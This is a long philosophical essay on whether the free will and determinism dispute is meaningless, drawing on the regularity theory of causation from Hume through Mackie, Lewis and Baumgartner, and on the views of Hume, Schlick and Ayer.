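# Free will, determinism and the regularity theory of causation: whether the dispute is meaningless

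## Determinism, free will and three ways a question can be meaningless

The problem of free will and determinism is whether people can have the control over their actions that moral responsibility requires if the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens. Most philosophers who write about it answer yes or no, but a smaller group thinks there is no real dispute. Some of them start from the regularity theory of causation, which says that a cause and its effect are instances of a pattern in which one sort of event regularly follows another, with no power or necessity behind the pattern. If that is all causation is, they argue, then nothing ever makes anyone do anything, and the question whether determinism excludes free will rests on a mistake or has no content, a position known as the deflationary view.

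To judge whether the dispute is meaningless, we need to know what the two sides disagree about and what "meaningless" means, since philosophers have used the word for quite different complaints. An example from Beebee and Mele's *Humean Compatibilism* helps with both. Fred has not yet decided whether to have toast for breakfast tomorrow, though in fact he will. Suppose he wonders tonight whether he could skip breakfast instead.

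It is already true that Fred will eat toast tomorrow, but Beebee and Mele deny that this alone makes him unable to skip breakfast. It follows that he will not skip it, not that he cannot, just as his having eaten toast yesterday does not show that he had no choice about it then. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism*, philosophers almost universally agree that truths about our future actions do not threaten free will. Any threat to Fred's free will would have to come from something stronger than such a truth.

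### What determinism is

Determinism is the thesis that a complete statement of the laws of nature and of the state of the world at one time entails everything that happens afterwards. Some statements entail another when they cannot all be true while it is false. Let P be a full description of the world on some day a century before Fred's birth, L a statement of all the laws, and T the statement that Fred has toast tomorrow. If determinism is true, then:

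*Necessarily, if P and L are both true, T is true.*

The necessity belongs to the whole conditional, not to T by itself. If P or L had been false, T might have been false too.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* explains, the description P has to cover more than the complete state of the solar system a month ago, because starlight that was then still outside it may arrive tonight, catch someone's eye and change what she does. In many physical theories, the present state and the laws also entail the past, though people who worry about free will usually ignore this.

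The best-known illustration of determinism comes from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the position of everything at a single instant, and can analyse all this information. It would be certain of everything, past and future. Laplace also called the present state of the universe the effect of the state before it and the cause of the state that follows. But determinism as defined above requires neither such an intelligence nor a chain of causes.

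A deterministic world may be unpredictable to everyone in it. On an ideal billiard table with a convex obstacle in the middle, two shots that start out almost identically soon follow very different paths, because each bounce off the obstacle magnifies the difference. The starting conditions and the laws of motion entail every path, but nobody who measures those conditions with finite precision can forecast the ball's motion for long. Prediction also does not require determinism. Anyone who knows Fred's habits can predict with some confidence that he will have toast, whatever the laws are like.

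The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* also notes that determinism is not the claim that every event has a cause. If a cause can make its effect likely without guaranteeing it, every event might have a cause even if determinism is false. Keeping causes out of the definition also avoids a practical problem. *Causal Determinism* gives the example of Ted, who sees that a football game is starting and goes to the fridge for a beer. The events just before he gets up are a sufficient cause of his going only if nothing interferes, and the list of things that might interfere (bad news on the phone, an asteroid, perhaps Ted's deciding not to bother) has no obvious end. Those events also include his thirst and his fond memories of other Saturdays, which look more like his reasons than like a threat to his freedom, unlike the state of the world in 1900 together with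 the laws. The distinction between determinism and causation will be important because the deflationary view begins with a theory of causes.

Fatalism, unlike determinism, holds that certain things will happen no matter what we do, because the gods have willed or foreseen them or because the universe has a purpose. If Fred were fated to eat toast for breakfast, he would eat it even if he decided not to. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws of nature also entail his decision, and he eats the toast because he decides to. The definition of determinism does not imply that he would still eat it if he decided not to.

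Nobody knows whether the world is deterministic. Quantum mechanics, as most physicists have understood it, gives only probabilities for events such as the decay of a radium atom, but in 1952 David Bohm produced a deterministic version of the non-relativistic theory that makes the same predictions. The dispute about free will doesn't depend on which version is right, because it is about what would follow if determinism were true.

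### Free will and the standard positions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) uses the term for a significant kind of control over one's actions. Philosophers usually explain this control either as the ability to do otherwise ("leeway") or as being the source of one's actions ("sourcehood"). Robert Kane, quoted in *Leeway vs. Sourcehood Conceptions of Free Will*, includes both ideas in his description of what it is like to choose. He says we feel that it is up to us what we do, which means that we could have done otherwise, and we feel that the ultimate control of our actions lies in us and not in factors outside us.

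A person can do something willingly without being able to do otherwise. John Locke, in *Of Power*, a chapter of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, imagines a sleeping man whom others carry into a room with a person he longs to see and lock in. He wakes, is delighted with the company, and stays willingly. Locke says that his staying is voluntary but that he is not at liberty, since he could not have left. A philosopher who cares chiefly about the source of an action might reply that the man stays because he wants to, and that the locked door, which he never tries, makes no difference to his responsibility.

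Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist in a deterministic world, and incompatibilism is the view that it cannot. Neither view implies that determinism is true or that it is false. Incompatibilists who believe that we have free will are called libertarians (a sense unrelated to the political doctrine), and they must hold that determinism is false. Hard determinists are incompatibilists who believe that determinism is true and conclude that we lack free will. The best-known argument for incompatibilism, the consequence argument, is that we have no say over the laws of nature or the remote past, and therefore none over what follows from them.

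Traditional compatibilists, among whom Beebee and Mele count G. E. Moore and A. J. Ayer, agree with their opponents that freedom requires the ability to do otherwise, but they think determinism leaves this ability in place. John Fischer holds a different view, which he calls semicompatibilism. On this view, even if determinism would deprive Fred of the ability to skip breakfast, he can still be morally responsible for what he does, because responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise.

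PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, last surveyed the profession in late 2020. Its *Survey Results* reports that, of the 1,758 philosophers who answered the question on free will, 59 percent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, 19 percent libertarianism and 11 percent "no free will". The last group probably includes some who are not hard determinists, since one can deny free will without believing in determinism. On laws of nature, 31 percent of 1,554 respondents favoured a Humean view, on which laws are, roughly, patterns in what happens, and 54 percent favoured a non-Humean one. These figures are rough guides, because fewer than a quarter of the philosophers PhilPapers approached completed the survey. They also do not show how many philosophers hold a regularity theory of causation, because the question about causation did not offer it as an answer.

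### Three charges of meaninglessness

One way to call a question meaningless is to say that its words express nothing anyone could test. P. F. Strawson (1962) began *Freedom and Resentment* by noting that some philosophers say they do not know what the thesis of determinism is, and he counted himself among them. This was more a confession than an argument, and he admitted to having some inkling of what people were talking about. He spent the lecture trying to reconcile those who think determinism would undermine moral responsibility with those who think it would not.

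Patrick Suppes came closer to an argument in 1993. He used theorems about dynamical systems to argue that some processes fit a deterministic description and an indeterministic one equally well, however many observations we make, so experience can refute neither determinism nor its denial. *Causal Determinism* urges caution about this. An observer who notes every thirty seconds which quarter of the billiard table the ball is in will get a record that looks random, but if he notes every tenth of a second which two-centimetre square it is in, the record will look nothing like chance.

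But suppose Suppes is right, and we could never find out whether determinism is true. To conclude that the thesis is meaningless, we would still need the premise that a statement has no meaning unless some observation could count for or against it. The logical positivists of the last century defended a premise of that sort, but few philosophers accept it now. In any case, Fred can ask what would follow for him if determinism were true, even if he can't tell whether it is.

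A different complaint is that the concept of free will contradicts itself. P. F. Strawson's lecture mentions a moral sceptic who finds the notions of guilt, blame and responsibility "inherently confused", and his son Galen later argued for something close to this. In *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Galen Strawson (1994) argues that what people do for reasons depends on how they are mentally. Fred, for example, takes toast because he is hungry, likes toast and cares more about comfort than about his diet. To be truly responsible for taking it, he must be truly responsible for being like that, at least in the respects that count. He must therefore have consciously chosen to be like that, and brought it about. But nobody can make such a choice without some preferences or values to choose by. Fred would have to be responsible for those too, so he must have chosen them in the light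 of still earlier ones, and so on without end. He could escape this regress only by being the cause of himself, and nothing can be that.

If random events formed part of Fred's character, he is no more responsible for that part than for what he inherited, so the conclusion is the same whether determinism is true or false. Galen Strawson means an extreme sort of responsibility, one that would at least make sense of the idea that a person could justly go to heaven or hell for what he did. Much of the resistance to his argument is to his account of what such responsibility requires. Hartman, in *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, contends that common sense partly supports the demand for self-creation and partly contradicts it, and he judges the argument unsound. Galen Strawson grants that people ordinarily have a strong tendency to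 think that someone is responsible simply because he is fully aware of facing a choice, wherever his character came from.

Even if the argument works, "meaningless" seems to overstate the result. If someone asks whether it is possible to draw a round square, "no" is a good answer. Similarly, if the concept of free will is contradictory, then nobody has free will in any world, and incompatibilism is true for a reason unrelated to determinism.

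A question can also be meaningless because it presupposes something false. "When did Fred stop burning his toast?" has no right answer if Fred never burned any, although every word in it makes sense. Locke raised this kind of objection to the traditional question of whether the will is free, which he thought as senseless as asking whether a man's sleep is swift or his virtue square. He held that the will is a power, the mind's power to direct its thoughts and the body's movements, and that freedom is also a power, the power to do something or not as one chooses. Since he thought only agents have powers, he concluded that the question wrongly supposes one power can have another.

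Locke then asked a better question, whether the *man* is free, and answered that he is free so far as he can make an action happen or not happen by preferring one or the other. Fred's question survives this correction, since he is asking about himself. A harder question followed, whether a man is free to will one thing or the other. Locke called that absurd too, because one will would need a second to direct it, and the second a third. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* describes how his dismissal of the old question raised new ones about our freedom in willing, to which he gave divergent answers. A false presupposition spoils a question as worded, but the dispute continues if a better wording is available.

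Defenders of the deflationary view mainly argue that the question rests on a false presupposition. They say that anyone who asks whether determinism would prevent Fred from skipping breakfast assumes that causes or laws make him eat the toast, when his eating it is only part of a pattern. Sometimes they also argue that the words express nothing testable, because once we give up the idea of making, nothing in "the past determines the future" can be checked. The definition of determinism counts against both arguments, since it is about entailment and does not mention making. Defenders therefore have to show either that incompatibilists need more than entailment without acknowledging it, or that entailment by mere regularities amounts to too little to be worth disputing.

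Few philosophers seem to think this can be done. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for the free will question, 2.5 percent of respondents found the question too unclear to answer and 1 percent said there is no fact of the matter, about sixty people in total. Nearly five hundred respondents took a Humean view of laws, so even if all sixty were among them, the large majority of Humeans gave neither answer.

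## How causation is reduced to regular succession

The regularity theory goes back to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who looked for what ties a cause to its effect and could not find it. Later philosophers based a definition of causation on his result, found that it included things that are not causes, and revised it several times. These revisions matter here because the deflationary view depends on causation being nothing more than a pattern of succession.

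### Hume's search for a connection

Hume held that all our ideas are copies of impressions, or things we have felt through the senses or inwardly. If a word is obscure, he thought, we should ask which impression its idea comes from. In *Of the Idea of Necessary Connexion*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748), he asks this about "power", "force" and "necessary connexion".

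Hume begins with one billiard ball striking another. We see only the first ball arrive and the second move off. If we could see a power in the first ball, he argues, we could predict its effect the first time we watched a collision, and nobody can.

Hume thinks we don't find the missing impression in ourselves either, even when we decide to lift an arm and it goes up. This is the obvious place for a believer in free will to look. Only experience teaches us that the will moves the tongue and fingers but not the heart or liver. If we felt its power, we would know why it moves some organs and not others. When a man whose arm has just become paralysed tries to move it, he is as conscious of having the power as a healthy man is. Anatomy also shows that the will acts first on muscles and nerves, which the person may know nothing about. When Fred reaches for his toast, he is aware of wanting it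 and of his hand moving, but not of anything that connects the two.

Hume's argument so far seems to imply that words like "power" are "absolutely without any meaning", which would suit the deflationary view. But he then finds a way to avoid this conclusion. After watching many similar collisions we do start to call the two events connected, although nothing about the balls has changed. Hume points out in *Of the idea of necessary connexion*, the earlier treatment in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that the collision I see now is separate from one I saw a year ago, and that neither influences the other. The change is in the observer, whose mind now passes by habit from the sight of the first ball to the expectation that the second will move. He feels this transition, and the feeling is the impression that Hume was looking for. So "necessity" does have a meaning, but it stands for something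 in the mind, not in the balls.

In the *Enquiry*, Hume defines "cause" twice. By the first definition, a cause is an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second. By the second, a cause is an object that is followed by another and whose appearance always brings that other to mind. Something can meet one definition without meeting the other, since a pattern may go unnoticed, and people sometimes expect things because of a pattern that isn't there. The regularity theory develops the first definition.

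### Three conditions and one collision

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Regularity and Inferential Theories of Causation* (2021) states the theory in three conditions. A particular event *c*, of type C, is a cause of a particular event *e*, of type E, if and only if:

1. *c* is next to *e* in space and time, either directly or through a chain of neighbouring events (contiguity);
2. *c* comes before *e* (priority);
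3. every event of type C is followed by an event of type E (constant conjunction).

Suppose a white ball strikes a red ball at rest, and the red ball rolls away. The balls touch, so the events are contiguous. The strike happens before the red ball rolls, so it has priority. And whenever a ball of that sort strikes another in that way, the second ball rolls. According to the regularity theory, the white ball's making the red ball move consists only of these three facts.

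The third condition, regular succession, rules out coincidences that meet the first two. Fenton-Glynn, in *Causation*, illustrates this with the end of the film *Saving Private Ryan*, where Captain Miller fires his pistol at a German tank and the tank blows up just then because an aircraft has bombed it. The bullet's impact comes just before the explosion and right next to it. It does not count as a cause, however, because Miller has already hit the tank five times and no explosion followed.

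But under the third condition, whether this collision caused this movement also depends on whether similar collisions elsewhere, including future ones, are followed by similar movements. These patterns depend only on the Humean mosaic, which is the whole distribution of particular facts across space and time, so the mosaic also fixes which events cause which.

The theory also implies that causes are always sufficient for their effects, but only in the sense that the effect in fact always follows. It therefore excludes causes that merely make their effects likely. It does not imply that every event has a cause, so someone can accept it without accepting determinism.

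Scholars disagree about whether Hume held the regularity theory. Stathis Psillos thinks he did, "give or take a bit". Others, known as sceptical realists, think Hume believed in a real connection between cause and effect of which we can form only a hazy idea. Helen Beebee said in an interview with Richard Marshall that she prefers a third reading, in which we project our habit of inference onto events and so see them as joined. The question matters to historians of the free will debate because Hume applied his account of necessity to human liberty, but the answer does not affect the theory's merits.

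### Causes that need company

Constant conjunction is rarer than the simple theory requires. In 1843, John Stuart Mill imagined someone who eats a particular dish and dies of it. Other people eat the same dish and live, so deaths do not regularly follow such meals. Mill thought that death follows whenever certain circumstances are combined, such as eating this dish and having a certain bodily constitution. He concluded that the real cause is the whole combination, including the absence of anything that would have prevented the effect, and that we pick out only one part of it when we say that the dish killed the man.

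J. L. Mackie kept Mill's combinations but let each part count as a cause. In his example from 1965, a house catches fire and experts blame a short circuit. Suppose that one combination always followed by a fire is:

- a short circuit, flammable material nearby, and no working sprinkler.

A house can also burn down in other ways, for instance because someone knocks over a lighted oil stove next to the curtains. The short circuit is *insufficient* by itself, since nothing burns without flammable material. It is a *necessary* part of its combination, because plenty of houses with flammable material and no sprinkler never catch fire. The whole combination is *unnecessary*, since the stove could have started the fire, but it is *sufficient*. Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition of the fire, after the initials of these four words. On his theory, a cause is at least an INUS condition,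 and the other parts of its combination must also be present on the occasion.

By this standard, the flammable material and the missing sprinkler are causes as much as the short circuit is. Mackie did not count some circumstances, such as the oxygen in the air, as causes because he treated them as the background against which we look for causes. As Fenton-Glynn explains, the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré thought that which factor we call "the" cause depends on what is abnormal. In a laboratory that keeps oxygen out for safety, we might well say that oxygen caused a fire.

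### Accidental patterns and the laws of nature

A harder problem is that many regularities are not causal. The sun rises after the cock crows, but the crowing does not cause the sunrise. In a purer case, Fenton-Glynn imagines that only one atom of a very rare isotope ever exists, and that it happens to decay next to Abraham Lincoln just before he gives the Gettysburg Address. Every decay of that isotope is then followed by a famous speech, but the decay does not cause the speech.

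Mill answered that the regularity must be a law of nature, not an accident. That helps only if we can say what a law is without bringing necessity back in. David Armstrong thought we could not. He held that it is a law that all Fs are Gs only if there is a necessary connection between being F and being G. This is a form of necessitarianism, the view that laws make things happen or rule things out.

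Followers of Hume reply with the best-system account. If we knew every particular fact in the history of the universe, we could try to organise this knowledge as a set of axioms from which the rest follows. A system with a single plain axiom would be simple, but we could derive very little from it. If we made every fact an axiom, we could derive everything, but we would not have organised the facts. The best system balances simplicity and informativeness, and the laws are the generalisations it contains. Mill had an early version of this idea, and Frank Ramsey stated it clearly in 1928. David Lewis added in 1973 that if several true systems tie for best, the laws are the generalisations common to all of them.

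On this view, "cocks crow before sunrise" is not a law. A system that describes how the Earth turns and how light travels already accounts for every sunrise, and adding a generalisation about cocks would make it longer for almost no gain. In the interview with Marshall, Beebee imagines an undiscovered insect, the snarg, which no human ever happens to come within six feet of. "Nobody comes within six feet of a snarg" is as true and exceptionless as any law of physics. A Humean would say that the only difference between it and a law is that it isn't part of the best system.

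The drawback is that laws seem to depend partly on us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the patterns would exist even if nobody did, but which of them are laws depends on how we measure simplicity and weigh it against informativeness. Since causes need laws, what causes what depends on this too. How events are sorted into types also seems to depend partly on us, because any two events are alike in some respects and different in others. Lewis responded that some properties are natural and divide the world objectively, and he took their naturalness as a basic fact that needs no analysis. Critics also object that laws of this sort cannot explain or constrain anything.

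Laws also help, up to a point, with events that happen only once. A giant meteor presumably killed the dinosaurs. But it isn't true that dinosaurs die out whenever a giant meteor hits the Earth, since there are none left to kill. We could define the cause more narrowly, as a giant meteor hitting the Earth while dinosaurs are alive. Then the regularity is true, but it may have only one instance, like the one linking the decaying atom to the speech. A Humean can answer that the laws of physics and biology, which have countless instances, entail the extinction when combined with the facts about the meteor and the animals, while no laws connect the atom's decay to Lincoln's speech in this way.

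On the regularity theory, whether this meteor killed these animals depends partly on events on distant planets. I doubt what I have said will satisfy someone who finds that absurd, but such a person already thinks that a single cause does something to its effect.

### Two effects of one cause

The most damaging objection was that even when a regularity follows from the laws, the earlier event may not cause the later one. In an example from Bertrand Russell, factory hooters sound in Manchester at five o'clock, and workers in London stop work a moment later. The hooters reliably come first, but they don't make the Londoners stop, because nobody in London can hear them. Both events are caused by the clocks reaching five.

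Mackie saw that his theory gives the wrong answer here. Let us assume, to keep things short, that five o'clock is always enough to set off the hooters and to send the Londoners home. The hooters also sound during drills, and the Londoners also leave when there is a fire alarm. Write C for five o'clock, M for the Manchester hooters, D for a drill, W for the London workers leaving and A for an alarm. If nothing else ever brings about either effect, then:

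*M if and only if C or D.*

*W if and only if C or A.*

Suppose that the hooters sound and there is no drill. Then it must be five o'clock, because nothing else could have set them off, and at five o'clock the Londoners leave. So "M and not D" is sufficient for W, and M is a necessary part of it, since the absence of a drill is not sufficient on its own. The Manchester hooters are therefore an INUS condition of the Londoners' leaving. Requiring the regularities to be laws does not help, because if the two regularities above are laws, this one follows from them.

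Mackie tried to add the requirement that a cause be prior to its effect in a special sense. Silencing the Manchester hooters would not have kept the Londoners at work, whereas silencing the London ones would have. But he wanted an account that did not rest on what agents can prevent, and he did not think the one he gave succeeded.

### Lewis's turn to counterfactuals

Lewis stated the regularity theory precisely in 1973 in order to reject it. On this version, *c* causes *e* if both occur and if the laws, some particular facts and the occurrence of *c* together entail that *e* occurs, but do not entail it without *c* or without the laws. The hooters pass this test. So do some effects, which the test therefore counts as causes of their own causes. If only one sort of thing can bring about *e*, the laws let us infer the cause from the effect as well as the effect from the cause. Hume's rule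 that causes come before their effects would exclude these cases, but not the hooters, which do come first.

*The Metaphysics of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) illustrates a third kind of failure with a story about Suzy and Billy, who both have a grudge against a neighbour. Billy says he will throw a rock at the neighbour's window, so Suzy stays at home to give herself an alibi, and Billy breaks the window. If Billy had had no grudge, Suzy would have broken it herself. Given the circumstances and the laws of nature, Suzy's grudge guarantees that one of them will break the window, so the theory counts her grudge as a cause, although it played no part in what happened.

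Lewis's alternative starts from a remark Hume added to his first definition, that if the first object had not existed, the second would not have existed either. This is a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if something had been different, so it does not restate the definition, although Hume introduces it with "in other words". According to Lewis, *e* depends on *c* if *e* would not have occurred without *c*, and *c* is a cause of *e* if a chain of such dependences leads from *c* to *e*.

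If the Manchester hooters had been silent, the Londoners would still have gone home, so the hooters are not a cause. Lewis holds the earlier events fixed and supposes that the hooters failed, so it would still have been five o'clock. The window would have broken even if Billy had had no grudge, but a chain leads from his grudge to the broken glass. Without the grudge he would not have thrown the rock, and without his throw the window would have survived, because by then Suzy was at home.

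Lewis's account is still Humean, though it may not look it, because he held that the truth of a claim about what would have happened depends only on what actually happens. On his account, a counterfactual is true if, among the possible situations where its first part is true, its second part holds in those most like the actual world. This likeness depends on particular facts and on the laws of the actual world, and the laws are just the best system's summary of the actual facts. So the Humean mosaic still determines what causes what, and Lewis has given up the simple link between causes and regularities without adding any necessary connection. This helps the deflationary view, because a Humean has another account of causation even if the regularity theory fails.

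### Pruning the regularities

Counterfactual theories also have problems. If two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, his death does not depend on either shot, though most of us would call both shots causes. A regularity theory counts both as causes, since each shot is sufficient for his death. This is one reason some philosophers have returned to regularity theories.

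Baumgartner argues in *Regularity Theories Reassessed* that critics gave up on regularity theories too soon. Mackie removed redundant parts from each sufficient combination of conditions, so that singing while striking a match does not count as a cause of the flame, but he did not remove redundant combinations from the list of alternatives. Following a proposal by Gerd Graßhoff and Michael May, Baumgartner requires that no combination can be removed from the list without leaving some occurrence of the effect uncovered.

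In the hooters case, the unpruned regularity is:

*W if and only if (M and not D) or C or A.*

Removing each alternative in turn shows which ones the list needs. Without "M and not D", the list still covers every occasion on which the Londoners leave, since they leave only at five o'clock or when there is an alarm. Without A, it misses the afternoon when an alarm empties the factories at three. Without C, it misses any day on which Manchester holds a drill at exactly five and London has no alarm, because the Londoners leave although "M and not D" is false. So C and A stay and the alternative involving the hooters is dropped, which gives the correct result, *W if and only if C or A*.

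The last of these steps works only if Manchester actually holds a drill at five at some time. If it never did, "M and not D" would be true on exactly the same occasions as C, and we could not choose between them by pruning. A regularity theorist has no right to say that a drill *could* have been held at five, so he has to hope that what actually happens is varied enough.

The result also depends on which factors we have considered. Someone who had not thought of the clock might conclude that "M and not D" is a cause of W, and would have to withdraw that conclusion later. Baumgartner therefore calls a factor a direct cause only if it remains in the result no matter how many further factors we add, and he traces indirect causes through chains of direct ones.

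He also derives the direction of causation from the pattern, without relying on the order of events in time. Five o'clock is sufficient for the Londoners to leave, but they may also leave because of an alarm, so their leaving is not sufficient for it to be five o'clock. This method works only if every effect has at least two alternative causes.

So far this account concerns types of event. Andreas and Günther (2024), in *A Regularity Theory of Causation*, use the pruned regularities to say which particular events caused which. Suppose that on an ordinary afternoon five o'clock comes, the hooters sound and the Londoners leave, with no drill and no alarm. To test a suspected cause, we first collect as many of the day's facts as we can without being able to infer from them that the Londoners leave. Then we add the suspected cause and see whether their leaving follows, reasoning only from causes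 to effects. To prevent reasoning from effects to causes, Andreas and Günther delete the regularity that has the suspected cause as its effect.

Five o'clock passes the test. We cannot infer from "no drill" and "no alarm" whether the Londoners leave, and adding any other fact about the day would settle the question. If we add that it is five o'clock, their leaving follows from *W if and only if C or A*.

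When we test the hooters, we delete *M if and only if C or D* and add the fact that the hooters sound to the same two facts. Without the deleted regularity, we can no longer work back from the hooters to the clock, so nothing follows about London. Nothing follows about London from the only other collection we could have started with, "the hooters sound" and "no alarm", either, so the Manchester hooters are not a cause.

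Andreas and Günther's full theory has two more conditions, one to keep the paths between cause and effect intact and one concerning what is normal. If my neighbour promised to water my plant and didn't, we say that her failure killed it, but we don't say this of the millions of other people who failed to water it. Andreas and Günther explain the difference by proposing that an absence counts as a cause only if it violates a norm that applies in the situation. They accept that causation then reduces to particular facts together with departures from norms. Some of these norms are moral, which is awkward for anyone who hopes to determine what people are responsible for by first determining what they caused.

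In a second paper from the same year, Andreas and Günther gave up on the reduction, at least for the time being, because their theory had inherited a difficulty from Baumgartner's. If all we know about Suzy and Billy is that the window breaks whenever either has a grudge, we can't distinguish their case from one in which both throw rocks at once. To tell the two apart, Baumgartner has to assume that we have described the case completely. But a complete description may include a pair such as "Billy throws if and only if he has a grudge", in which one cause matches one effect and the regularity is the same in both directions. Baumgartner's remedy for such pairs is to find another cause, which is impossible if the description already includes them all.

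In the new theory, Andreas and Günther take the direction of each law as given. The first paper grants that real effects seem to have several possible causes, so the difficulty may lie more in philosophers' small models than in the world. A regularity theorist could also return to Hume and let time supply the direction, but would then have to rule out causes that come after their effects or at the same moment. If the direction has to come from outside the theory, it adds only a way to tell cause from effect, not a power that forces the effect to happen.

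### What the reduction leaves out

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regularity theorists do without causal powers, necessary connections, and any relation in which the cause produces the effect. They also don't use these to explain why events follow regular patterns. They can still say that the white ball made the red one move, but they mean that the two events belong to a certain kind of pattern. On their view, the red ball had to move only in the sense that balls struck in this way always do.

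Hume admitted that his definitions describe a cause by things "foreign" to it, namely other events or an observer's expectations. He thought no better definition was possible because we do not know what we are asking for when we ask what the connection is. This argument depends on his view that every idea copies an impression, which would also make it hard to explain how the word "electron" has meaning. Present-day Humeans have a more modest reason for leaving out causal powers. If patterns of events already account for all our predictions and all our talk of causes, we need not suppose that there is anything more to causation.

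## Whether the dispute confuses causation with compulsion

According to the older deflationary argument, determinism seems to threaten freedom only because we confuse having a cause with being under compulsion. It has four steps:

1. A cause and its effect are instances of a regular succession, and nothing more.
2. Regular succession does not force anything to happen.
3. The opposite of freedom is being forced. A person acts unfreely only if something forces him to act as he does, or stops him from doing what he wants.
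4. So the fact that an action has causes does not make it unfree.

Suppose Fred's hunger causes him to have toast. By the first step, this means that his hunger and his breakfast belong to a pattern, and a pattern cannot force him to eat. The third step is instead a claim about freedom, which someone could accept or reject whatever he thinks causes are. Hume, Moritz Schlick and A. J. Ayer each defended a version of the argument, but they meant slightly different things when they dismissed the traditional problem.

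### Hume's reconciling project

Hume's *Of Liberty and Necessity* follows his search for a necessary connexion in the *Enquiry*. He begins by noting that people have argued about liberty for two thousand years, although it is a matter of everyday experience. He therefore suspects that they attach different ideas to the same words, and that a few clear definitions would have ended the argument.

Hume means by "necessity" only that similar events go together and that we infer one from the other. He thinks both are as common in human affairs as in mechanics. A man who leaves a purse of gold on the pavement at Charing Cross at noon has as little reason to expect to find it there an hour later as to expect it to fly away. A prisoner would rather try to break through the stone and iron of his cell than try to persuade the jailer, because he thinks the stone and iron are more likely to give way.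 When a good-natured person snaps at us, we suppose that he has toothache or has missed his dinner, much as a clockmaker looks for dust when a clock stops.

In practice, everyone believes that human actions are necessary in this sense. Hume thinks people deny it because they imagine they see something more than regular succession when bodies collide. They look into their own minds, feel nothing like that between motive and action, and conclude that the will is exempt from necessity.

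Hume defines "liberty" as the power to act or not act as we choose. Everyone who is not a prisoner in chains has this power. Liberty defined as the absence of necessity, rather than of constraint, would just be chance, and he argues that chance would destroy responsibility. If a crime did not come from something lasting in the criminal's character, he would be as innocent after it as on the day he was born.

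When Hume calls the dispute "merely verbal", he means that the two sides agree about all the facts and differ over what to call them, not that their words are nonsense. Anyone who disagrees has to point out, in the behaviour of material things, a necessity beyond the succession of events and our inference from one to another.

Hume also admits that his definitions do not remove every objection. If our actions are as necessary as the motions of matter, a chain of causes runs from the creation of the world to each of our choices, and a man who lights the fuse of a mine is answerable for the explosion however long the fuse is. Hume treats this as a puzzle about God: either our crimes are not crimes at all, or God is to blame for them. He replies that we cannot help blaming people. A man who has lost his money to a robber is not consoled by the thought that everything serves the good of the whole.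 Hume says that human reason cannot explain how God could then escape the blame.

In his reply, he predicts that we will go on blaming people, but he does not say whether we should. The objection also works without God. An incompatibilist can start the causal chain with the state of the world a century before our birth, and ask how we can be responsible for what follows from it.

### Laws that describe and laws that command

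Schlick belonged to the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers and scientists who thought philosophy should clarify statements and not add to them. In "When Is a Man Responsible?", a chapter of his *Problems of Ethics* (1930), he wrote that Hume had settled the "pseudo-problem" of free will long ago, and that it was a scandal to keep devoting paper and ink to it.

Schlick blamed the confusion on the word "law". As Bonicalzi (2024) explains in *Free Will: A Pseudo-Problem?*, he distinguished the laws of a state from the laws of nature. A state uses its laws to tell people what to do, and threatens those who would rather do something else. A law of nature only describes what happens. Celestial mechanics, for example, describes the planets' orbits but doesn't force the planets to follow them. Schlick thought the laws of psychology were also descriptions, in this case of how people come to want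 and choose things. Since compulsion has to go against a desire, he concluded that these laws cannot compel anyone.

Schlick thought this confusion led to two more. People take the universality of a law of nature to mean that nothing can resist it, when it means only that the law has no exceptions. They then assume that freedom means exemption from causes. He thought responsibility instead requires freedom of conduct, which a person has when nothing stops him from acting on his desires.

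Schlick supported this with an account of punishment, which he thought should educate people, not take revenge on them. He held that asking who is responsible for a crime means asking whose motives punishment could improve. If one man threatens another into stealing, we should punish the man who made the threat. We excuse the mentally ill because promises and threats would not change what they do. Saying that a thief could have acted otherwise means that he would have done so if he had had other motives.

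Schlick's "pseudo-problem" was therefore the question whether the will is exempt from causal law. He replaced it with the question whether a particular person was able to do what he wanted, which we can answer case by case. His argument relies only on the ambiguity of "law", not on the Vienna Circle's logical positivist test of meaning. Bonicalzi also observes that Schlick's solution is close to Hume's, and that the incompatibilist Peter van Inwagen counts Schlick as a compatibilist. Compatibilists who say that determinism leaves us all the freedom that responsibility needs are answering the traditional question, not showing that it has no answer. Norman Swartz also contrasts describing with governing in his article *Laws of Nature* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and draws from this the stronger conclusion that the problem itself dissolves.

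### Ayer on the thief and the kleptomaniac

Ayer begins *Freedom and Necessity* (1946) by taking the problem more seriously. He says that we hold people responsible only if they could have acted otherwise, and that if causal laws govern everything we do, it is not clear how anyone could have. He does not claim to know that such laws govern everything we do. A scientist may always hope to find a law behind an action that looks random, but there may not be one.

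That possibility does not help the believer in free will, however. If someone's choice is an accident, Ayer thinks it irrational to hold the person responsible for it. If it is not an accident, it presumably has a causal explanation. Saying that the choice came from the person's character, and that the person made that character, does not avoid the dilemma, because we can ask whether it was an accident that the person made it that way. Karl Popper later called it absurd to suppose that nothing lies between chance and determinism, and many philosophers now accept causes that make their effects likely without guaranteeing them. The simple regularity theory does not allow for such causes, so relying on it here makes Ayer's dilemma look stronger than it may be.

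Ayer's solution is to contrast freedom with constraint and not with causation. If a man points a pistol at my head and tells me to hand over my money, I can still refuse, but no reasonable person would expect me to. If someone has dominated me for so long that I obey without thinking, my own deliberations no longer affect what I do. A kleptomaniac is unfree in a similar way. He steals even if he resolves not to, whereas an ordinary thief who made that resolution could keep it.

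Ayer then raises the obvious objection that if causes also settle what the ordinary thief resolves to do, he is no freer than the kleptomaniac, since all causes necessitate their effects equally. Ayer replies that they do if "necessitate" just means "cause", but not if it means "compel". For Ayer, if a psychoanalyst explains someone's behaviour by a childhood event, this means only that people with such experiences generally behave in such ways later, and that this person is another instance.

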